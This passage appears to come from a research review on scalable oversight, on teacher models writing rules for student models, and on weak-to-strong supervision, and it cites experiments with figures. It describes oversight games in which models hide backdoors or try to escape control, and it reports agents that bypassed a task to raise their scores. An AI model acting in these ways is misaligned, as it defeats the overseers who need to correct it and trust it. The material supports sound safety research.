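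Reviewers will find it harder to judge whether a rule is true. The false claim that Web of Lies puzzles always have definite answers sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the puzzles were made. Experience with the teacher may not help either. When people never learned the right answers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times. Reviewers should therefore see each rule alongside the student's results with and without it.

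Omissions are even harder to catch because no sentence is wrong. A playbook for a bank's service agent could give sound advice on refunds, cards and complaints but never mention checking the customer's identity. Models are especially bad at noticing such gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them a document and a copy with parts removed, and they did poorly at identifying what was missing. Marking the places where text had been removed helped a lot.

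People may be better than models at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written medical notes, cites an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The paper also found that a model could catch a missing fact when it checked the facts one at a time. This suggests listing the situations a playbook has to cover before reading what the teacher wrote, then checking the playbook for each one.

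A rule can also be true and still do harm in the wrong setting. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer service agent correctly learned from its records that refunds went with high ratings, then began offering refunds nobody had asked for, which cost the business money. In another example, a patient had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, which is reasonable for someone who is anxious.

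Good general procedures can fail in the same way, even when their author is competent and honest. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined 125 failures caused by skills. In 46 of them, the agent carried out a required part of the task incorrectly, and agents often treated a skill's examples or default settings as requirements. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning and scheduling problems, skills written by human experts helped GPT-5.4 with hard problems but lowered its results on easier ones.

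*SkillsBench* (2026) reports that the skills that lowered scores typically set out a procedure that was correct in principle but too heavy or too fragile for routine use. It proposes that every skill state where it applies, how much work it should take and what simpler method to fall back on. A reader can easily check that a teacher has included those limits, but the developer has to run the student on tasks just inside and just outside them to find out whether they are in the right place.

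## Scalable oversight, where the supervisor is the weaker party

A developer can test where a rule stops working only if they can recognise a good result. In scalable oversight, the weaker supervisor often can't recognise one. The table compares the teacher methods described so far with scalable oversight arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who is stronger | Who judges success | Is there ground truth? | What changes |
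|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher writes rules for a student | Usually the teacher | Usually an answer key or a test | Usually | The student's prompt |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The model under supervision | The weaker supervisor | Not in the intended use | The stronger model's weights or prompt |
| Debate between models | The models that argue | A person or a weaker model | Not in the intended use | What the judge knows |
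| Imitative generalisation | The system that searches for a useful text | People, plus known answers to old cases | For old cases only | The text that people work from |
| Teaching people a model's failures | Either | An answer key | Yes | What people expect of the model |

Researchers who test the methods in the middle rows have the right answers. They hide these answers from the supervisor and use them afterwards to check how well the supervision worked.

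### The problem moves to the teacher

Having a strong model correct a weaker one moves the oversight problem rather than solving it, because someone still has to decide whether to trust the strong model. Suppose an insurer uses 500 small agents to assess claims, and a strong teacher model writes their rules. The manager who used to judge the agents' decisions now has to judge the teacher's rules, and the teacher may know far more insurance law than the manager does. A wrong rule also reaches all 500 agents at once.

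Moving the oversight problem from the weaker models to the teacher can still be very useful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to keep up. If 500 agents each make 200 decisions a day, nobody can read all 100,000, but one person can read a playbook of a few hundred words and check a sample of decisions. If that person has good independent reasons to trust the teacher, one careful judgment about it helps them oversee many weaker systems.

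The same source warns that AI agents assigned to monitor others are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. The second problem applies less to a playbook, because the model gets its rules before an error happens. But the first applies fully, so the value of a trusted teacher depends on how well a weaker party can judge a stronger one.

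### Sandwiching

No AI system broadly exceeded human abilities in 2022, so Bowman and colleagues simulated the problem of supervising one with sandwiching experiments, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts only evaluate the result at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both good and debunked research. If a method kept succeeding in such tests, people might eventually have good reason to use it where no expert could check the outcome.

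Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways. They let participants chat with the model, an assistant with 52 billion weights, but not retrain it, and they used existing answer keys in place of the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other had five minutes to answer each question from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. That is too little time to read the story, so this group had to rely on the model.

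| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model together did better than either alone, partly because the participants worked out the model's weaknesses and, in effect, wrote rules for themselves. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations they could look up.

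The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the right answer after each question. They probably learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The sample was also tiny, with eight people left after the researchers dropped one from each group of five for doing too well without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY).

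More worryingly, the four people's combined vote on MMLU questions was overconfident. When it reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

### Does a critic help a weak judge?

A supervisor who can't spot a false claim might do better if another model pointed it out. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

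In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy on subjects that few people know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market in supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate and played the consultant. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject.

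Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, chance could explain the 9-point difference in final scores. Each question had two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence helped somewhat in identifying correct judgments. Debate readers who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

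Weaker models gained less consistently than people did from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.07), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The first two already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A strong model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its answer. The same model, acting as an independent critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The last column below shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

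| Task | Strong model, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

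The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, because it is almost the same in the first two rows but only one judge gained. (With a simpler prompt, that judge's gain was 7.3 points, still clearly above zero.) The share of correct verdicts in which the gpt-oss judge did its own checking fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to only 16% to 31% with one, as it started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

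Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, and nearly all of it came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The explanation is well supported but still a hypothesis, because Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models. They also did not test it on tasks without a definite answer.

A person who has only the teacher's playbook to go on is in much the same position as a judge who hears one consultant. These results suggest asking an independent model for one critique of the rules and then checking the critique's specific claims. But nobody in either experiment judged general rules, which are harder to check than answers because they cover cases that haven't come up yet.

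### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the supervised model gets further ahead. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model receives one score for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

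chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal, and 1 time in 11 when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues worked out how quickly each score rises with a model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. These rates matter because greater general ability makes Houdini more dangerous only if it is useful in that particular game.

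In one version, called *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and so on. The table gives the estimated success rate of this method when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues before a judge who must find the true answer | 51.7% |
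| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who are trying to identify it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape its developer's control in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The rate for debate is much higher than the other three, but a judge would also be right half the time by tossing a coin between the two sides. All four rates fall further when the supervised system is stronger.

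An invented example shows why adding intermediate steps helps only up to a point. Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game. A single step leaves the Guard 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. With two steps, the sides are even each time, and the chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Four steps give the Guard a 76% chance each time and a 33% chance overall. With eight steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but the overall chance drops to 27% because all eight must succeed.

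These percentages aren't forecasts, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the games are much simpler than real oversight. In Wargames, for example, another language model made up the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were better hidden. The conclusion about chains is more general. If people trust a teacher because a weaker trusted model approved it, their trust depends on every approval in the chain being sound.

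### Imitative generalisation

In all these experiments, the supervisor judges one answer, or plays one game, at a time. But someone approves a playbook once, and it then affects many answers. The closest idea in the theory of oversight is *imitative generalisation*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020). Beth Barnes, who developed it with Christiano, discussed it in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

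A neural network trained on a set of cases with known answers, D, can learn a lesson that fits every case in D but fails on a set of new cases, D*, that differ from the old ones. In Barnes's example, the task is to identify dog breeds from photos. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some in D* are on grass. A network might learn that white ground means a husky. People would find that lesson implausible even if they had never heard of huskies.

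Imitative generalisation therefore looks for a text, *z*, that people find plausible and that lets them predict the known answers. It chooses the *z* that maximises

log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over every case *x* in D and its known answer *y*. Prior(*z*) is the probability people give to the text before they see the data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they give to the right answer when they take the text as true.

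Suppose there are two candidate texts. One states that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and people give it a prior probability of 1 in 100. According to the other, any dog on white ground is a husky, and people give that 1 in a million. If either text leads people to give each right label a probability of 95%, then for 100 photos (using natural logarithms) the scores are

wolf-like dog: ln(0.01) + 100 × ln(0.95) = −4.6 − 5.1 = −9.7

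white ground: ln(0.000001) + 100 × ln(0.95) = −13.8 − 5.1 = −18.9

The method picks the text with the higher score, which here is the sensible one. But suppose snow is easier to recognise than a wolf-like dog, so the second text gives 99% per photo. With 100 photos, its score is −14.8, which is still the lower of the two. Beyond about 220 photos it scores higher, because its advantage grows with each photo while the prior counts only once. More data of the same kind therefore favours the wrong lesson, and only photos of huskies away from snow would expose it.

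Once the method has found the best text, people use it to label a random sample of D*, including huskies on grass. A model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of D*. People apply what was learned from huskies on snow to huskies on grass, so the model only has to label more photos like the ones they labelled. Nobody could rate every candidate text by hand, so other models would learn to predict people's ratings during the search.

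People have to use the text to predict the answers, so a text that doesn't help them gets a low score. If the model were instead rewarded for its own correct predictions and for explanations that sounded sensible, it could predict in one way and explain in another.

The second term of the formula is close to what a teacher's validation set measures, with a student model in place of the people. Most teacher methods have nothing like the first term, although the human reviewers in TPD did something similar when they deleted principles they thought were wrong. The first term could help catch rules like the false one about Web of Lies puzzles. That rule raised accuracy, but anyone who knew that some puzzles have no definite answer would have given it a prior of almost zero.

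### When the text is too big to judge

A few sentences can describe a husky but can't hold everything a large network learns from its data. Christiano first imagined that *z* could be as long as a library, with other models helping people find the relevant passages. In later comments on the proposal, Christiano expected *z* to be roughly as large as the network and to look a lot like its weights. That would defeat much of the purpose, since people can't read weights. Barnes told AXRP that it would be horribly inefficient to write out in text everything learned by AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and that the text would leave people with no idea what was going on.

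One alternative is to let *z* be a network with written notes on what its parts detect, such as pointed ears or fur. People could then reject a husky detector that responded only to snow. This depends on explaining a network's inner workings accurately, which is itself a hard research problem.

A text could also get a high score by instructing people to copy the answers of a particular large network. It would fit the known cases perfectly, but people would again be trusting a network they don't understand. People could give that text a low prior, but the search would still select it unless it could find a readable text that fit those cases about as well.

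Even a readable text becomes hard to rate as it grows. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that statements that are each likely can be unlikely to all be true. If 1,000 independent statements are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real statements depend on each other, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer, and people can only consider a few of them at a time.

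Checking statements in pairs doesn't solve this, because three statements can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose three claims about one roll of a fair four-sided die are that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Any two of them are both true a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead that the roll is 2 or 3, any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. A reviewer who compares a playbook's rules two at a time could miss this kind of conflict.

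The data may also leave some parts of *z* untested. If *z* describes a breed that appears in none of the photos in D, that description has no effect on the second term, whether it is right or wrong. Christiano answered that the process for rating plausibility should examine every part of the text, so that no part is used for the first time on the new cases. This check can catch an odd or needless passage, but it can't show that a plausible one is true.

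Daniel Kokotajlo raised the further problem of rare failures in a comment on the proposal. Suppose the final model gives a disastrous answer once in every 10,000 questions. If people check 1,000 of its answers, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a disastrous one. Over the next 10,000 questions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

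When asked in 2021 whether researchers basically knew what a working version of imitative generalisation would look like, Barnes answered, "we really don't know". The proposal is best read as describing what people would need from a text before they could rely on it.

### Teaching people where a model fails

People can also use rules drawn from a model's mistakes to decide when to rely on it, which is a modest form of oversight. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues found groups of questions that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, had a model describe each group, and taught people the descriptions. This training did not improve people's performance when they answered MMLU questions with GPT-3.5's help.

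Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. To check, they measured two things for each group of similar questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

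A useful warning describes a group of questions that covers many of the model's errors and has a high ratio of wrong to right answers. "Complex problems" might cover most errors but also include many questions the model gets right. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means at least one in three answers is wrong. On school maths problems sorted by the skill they require, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. So there were patterns to teach, though fewer for the stronger model.

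The automatic descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues scored how well several methods recovered the known patterns, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 study never averaged above 3.25 when given the same kind of data. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored higher in most cases, and reached 4.47 for MMLU maths. Even this method doesn't guarantee a useful warning, since a description that scores 3 often leaves out something important.

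The earlier study also scored people on their answers, which doesn't show whether they can predict the model's failures. Someone may correctly expect the model to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves, so their score doesn't improve. Stringham and colleagues instead tested whether people could predict the failures. Twenty participants saw 20 questions and noted for each whether they would use the AI. They then learned the descriptions from the 2023 study and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting failures (p = 0.0009), with a large average improvement of 0.88 standard deviations.

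The result is encouraging but comes from a small convenience sample. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the paid online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. All participants received the teaching, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions a second time.

Teaching also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on general facts. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't clearly cover, and student models can misapply a playbook in the same way.

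In principle, a developer could use this approach on the teacher itself to learn which kinds of rules it tends to get wrong. But someone would first have to collect the teacher's mistakes, which requires an answer key.

### Rules for tasks that nobody can mark

Some of the tasks people most want help with, such as planning research or advising on long-term strategy, have no answer key. A developer can still ask a human or model judge to accept or reject each of the student's answers, and keep the rules that raise the acceptance rate. But this rate depends both on how good the answers are and on how easily the judge is misled.

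Suppose a student writes 100 research plans, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a hidden flaw. The judge accepts 90% of the sound plans and 40% of the flawed ones, for a total of 54 + 16 = 70. One rule gets the student to fix ten of the flawed plans, which raises the total to 63 + 12 = 75. Another rule fixes none of them but tells the student to present its reasoning more confidently, and the judge then accepts 60% of the flawed plans, for a total of 54 + 24 = 78. The second rule therefore scores higher in validation, even though it only makes flawed plans more convincing.

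As with the false rule about Web of Lies, a larger validation set wouldn't help, and neither would a second judge with the same blind spots. The teacher will produce such rules whenever it learns from the judge's approval and the judge favors confident writing, even without any intent to deceive.

Developers can test the rules on similar tasks that have known answers, as sandwiching does, or wait until some of the plans have succeeded or failed. Both methods give real evidence, but results on similar tasks may not carry over to the original task, and delayed results may come too late to prevent harm. On a task without ground truth, a playbook could do the kind of damage that a telecom playbook did with airline customers, and developers would not see it in the validation score.

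## Written feedback from a weaker model to a stronger one

A weak model that supervises a stronger one will sometimes teach it wrong answers. Researchers have found that the strong model can often give more accurate answers than the ones it was taught. In most of their experiments, the weak model labels each example with its answer, but in some recent ones it writes criticism or instructions.

### Learning from a weak model's labels

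Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the original experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could train models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people, much as sandwiching uses non-experts. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

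The larger model consistently did better than its supervisor, a result Burns and colleagues call *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They think this happens because the larger model already has most of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to bring it out.

For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

PGR = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

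If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the large model reaches 72%, the PGR is 12 / 20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite its supervisor's mistakes.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This task matters because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

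Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. GPT-4's original training text contained plenty of human-level work, but a superhuman model's training text may contain no examples of work at that model's level. Such a model would also have learned a lot about how people think, so it could learn to imitate its supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's.

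### Nearly closing the gap

By 2026 some experiments had recovered almost the whole gap. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a model with half a billion weights supervised one with 4 billion on chatbot preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

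The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that returned their score, and the best of many scores tends to overstate true performance. Some agents also bypassed the intended task. One told the strong model to choose the most common answer to each maths question, because that answer was usually right, without using the weak model. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

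Trying the methods on other tasks and models is a fairer test, and the results were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

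A simpler approach is to throw away the weak model's bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak model's activations whether each of that model's answers was right. On general-knowledge questions, about 98% of the labels they kept were correct. They then used those labels to train models of several sizes.

| Qwen3-14B, general-knowledge questions | Accuracy | PGR |
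|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79.4% | 0.78 |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| Trained on trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 |
| Trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 1 |

The weak supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 52.6%. The last column gives the PGR calculated from these scores. PGR can be misleading because a strong model that has learned nothing from its supervisor already gets 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring recovery from the untrained strong model's score. Measured this way, random weak labels recovered 87% of the possible gain and trusted ones recovered 101%. However, their filter needs correct labels for a related set of questions.

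Near-perfect recovery may also depend on testing the model on data from the same source as its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examined models that predict people's preferences. Its best method matched training on correct labels in that case, but on data from other sources it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels for those sources. Weak supervision accounted for only 0.23 points of that gap, and the change in data source accounted for the rest.

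### From labels to criticism

A weak model has to solve a problem to label it correctly, but it may be able to criticise an answer without solving the problem. It might notice that the answer ignores a condition or skips a case, and leave the stronger model to work out the correction. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested this idea in three steps. The strong model S answers a question *x*, the weak model W criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it:

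*a* = S(*x*), *c* = W(*x*, *a*), *r* = S(*x*, *a*, *c*)

Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave feedback to Phi-4, with 14 billion, on science questions from GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, a set of requests with checkable requirements. Qwen3-1.7B gave feedback to Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, a maths competition, though it solved only 40% of them itself.

| Percentage correct | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AIME |
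|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.51 | 61.61 | 71.67 |
| One answer, revised after a weak critique | 51.99 | 72.11 | 75.00 |
| Any of 16 answers | 83.84 | 77.82 | 86.67 |
| Any of 16 answers, each revised after its own critique | 90.40 | 90.76 | 90.00 |
| Any of 16 answers, all revised after one harmful critique | 83.33 | 87.99 | – |

With one answer per question, the gain on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198, and the gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. Chance could easily explain both. The gain on IFEval is much larger, at 10.5 points. The resulting score is also higher than the 67.99% Phi-4 gets from two independent answers when either one may count, so revising an answer helped more than sampling a second one.

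The results for 16 answers, which look more impressive, count a question as solved if any of the 16 is right. GPQA's questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score 99% on this measure. Even poor criticism can raise the score by making the strong model change its answer more often.

### How much does a second attempt explain?

Jin and colleagues never had the strong model revise its answer without a critique or in response to its own critique. Their experiments therefore can't separate the weak model's contribution from the benefit of revising the answer.

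The results for harmful critiques in the table suggest that simply having a chance to revise matters a great deal on IFEval. Where possible, Jin and colleagues picked a critique that had led Phi-4 to change a right answer to a wrong one, then used it for all 16 answers to that question. Phi-4 still scored 10 points more than it did without revision, almost four-fifths of the gain from ordinary critiques. On GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critiques apparently mattered there. Sharing one critique may also make the 16 revisions more alike, which would lower this score regardless of what the critique said.

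The same comparison with a single answer is hard to interpret. As the paper describes it, there is only one critique to choose from, so the "best", "random" and "worst" critiques should be identical. But their IFEval scores were 73.81%, 71.29% and 68.29%. Either the description omits a step or repeating the same revision can change the score by several points.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing comparison on writing tasks, although none of the critics was smaller than the model it criticised. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts under different conditions, and an automatic evaluator scored the results. The unrevised drafts averaged 72.33.

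| What Qwen3-8B received | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A critique from an untrained 120-billion-weight model | +1.49 |
| A critique from a trained 8-billion-weight model | +2.78 |

Revising without a critique produced about two-thirds of the gain from revising with the large untrained critic, and about a third of the gain from revising with the small trained one. The trained critic's advice also had to be about the draft being revised. In a separate test, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but they improved the revisions only slightly more than smaller critics' did. Using a larger model to make the revisions helped much more. This supports part of Jin and colleagues' argument, since the reviser's ability seems to matter more than the critic's size.

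In maths, an even larger share of the gain can come from reworking solutions without criticism. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B write eight solutions to each problem and rework each one four times, then took a vote. On a standard set of maths problems, voting on the original solutions gave 29.4% accuracy. Reworking them without a critique gave 55.6%, and adding the model's own critiques gave 58.0%.

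Showing a model its failed attempt can also make it do worse. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) examined 290 cases in which a very small model had failed a programming task eight times. Given the same number of further attempts each way, the model solved 26 when it started afresh, 8 when it was shown its failed program, and 26 when it was also given facts from the failed tests. Even accurate feedback therefore only matched starting again. Larger models may well use such feedback better.

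Specific, correct feedback can help a lot. In *RefineBench* (2025), asking models to improve their own answers over several turns changed their scores by between −2.5 and +2.6 points, and the best model reached only 31.3%. When the researchers told the models what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn. But a critic has to identify what is wrong to give such feedback, and a weak model often can't.

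Training can make a critic more useful. In *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-14B solved 14.4% of the problems from AIME 2025 at the first attempt and 14.5% after criticising itself. A critic trained on good examples of criticism judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, but its advice raised the score only to 15.0%, so a critic can evidently judge solutions well without giving useful advice. When the researchers also rewarded the critic for correct judgements and for advice that led to correct revisions, the score rose to 21.2%. Both rewards depend on knowing the right answers.

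A weak model's mistakes can also be useful when another model writes the criticism. In *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini explained errors made by small Qwen models, and the researchers put a few of these explanations in the prompt of a larger Qwen model. On a maths test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.2% with the explanations, 57.8% when it criticised and revised its own answers, and 55.3% with five correct worked examples. The explanations used about half as many tokens as self-criticism. They may help because related models make similar kinds of mistakes. However, the reported unaided score of 42.1% is surprisingly low, given that Bilal and colleagues measured 46.4% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on problems from the same collection.

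### Training on the critiques

Jin and colleagues also used critiques to train the strong model, so that it would no longer need the critic. They call the method *on-policy critique distillation* (OPCD), where "on-policy" means that the model learns from its own current answers. Each round has four steps.

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it.
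3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
4. The strong model learns to behave without the critique as it does with it.

For the last step, write *p*(· | *x*, *y*) for the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token when it has the question *x* and the first part *y* of its original answer. Write *p*(· | *x*, *f*, *y*) for the same probabilities when the prompt also includes the critique *f*. Training minimises

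KL( *p*(· | *x*, *y*) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *f*, *y*) )

summed over every position in the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same. The probabilities with the critique stay fixed during each update, so the model moves towards the behaviour that the critique produces. It then writes new answers, the critic criticises those, and the process repeats.

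On IFEval, Phi-4's average score rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and finished at 68.69%. On science questions from GPQA, Qwen3-4B rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% but finished at 39.26%, about one point above where it started. Jin and colleagues tested the model on the same 121 questions after each of ten rounds and reported the peak, which makes the GPQA result look better than it is.

A more basic problem is that filtering requires knowing whether each revised answer is correct, while Jin and colleagues present OPCD for situations where reliable labels may be unavailable. Checking is easy when a program can test the requirements or when there is an answer key. For a research plan with a hidden flaw, the developer would need a judge, and the only one available in this setting is the weak model.

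The filter can also keep critiques that didn't correct anything. If the first answer was right and the strong model repeats it, the critique passes the correctness check, and only the check on relevance and usefulness can remove it.

The training experiments compare the trained model only with the same model before training. A useful control would train on correct revisions made without a critique, because a developer who has the answers could select these without a weak critic. Another would let the weak model decide which critiques to keep. The existing results show that filtered critiques can improve a strong model, at least on IFEval, but not that a weak supervisor could improve it without an answer key.

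### A small model that learns to write instructions

Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, short for Weak-to-Strong Transfer, train the weak model instead. A small teacher reads each question and writes instructions for a larger student. It doesn't see the student's mistakes, but it learns from their consequences through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward is

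reward = student's average score with the instructions − student's average score without them

If the student solves a problem in four out of ten attempts without the instructions and seven out of ten with them, the teacher's reward is 0.3. Misleading instructions earn a negative reward. The teachers had 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, and the students had 7 or 8 billion.

The reported improvements are 98% on a set of maths problems, 45% on GSM8K and 134% on a test of helpful and harmless answers. These are relative gains, so they sound larger than they are. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the maths score must have started at about 50% or less. The 134% is harder to interpret because it is based on scores from two judge models built on GPT-2, a small, old model, and such scores have an arbitrary zero point.

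Without this training, the small teacher models' instructions did not improve the Qwen students' scores, and those from GPT-4o-mini slightly lowered the scores on GSM8K and on the helpfulness test. Saha and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that small teachers lowered larger students' scores when the teachers explained every question. Ge and colleagues conclude, as Huang and colleagues did for agents' skills, that solving a task and writing guidance for it are different abilities. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether a teacher can learn to write guidance without correct answers or a judge to supply the reward.

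### Taking turns to reason

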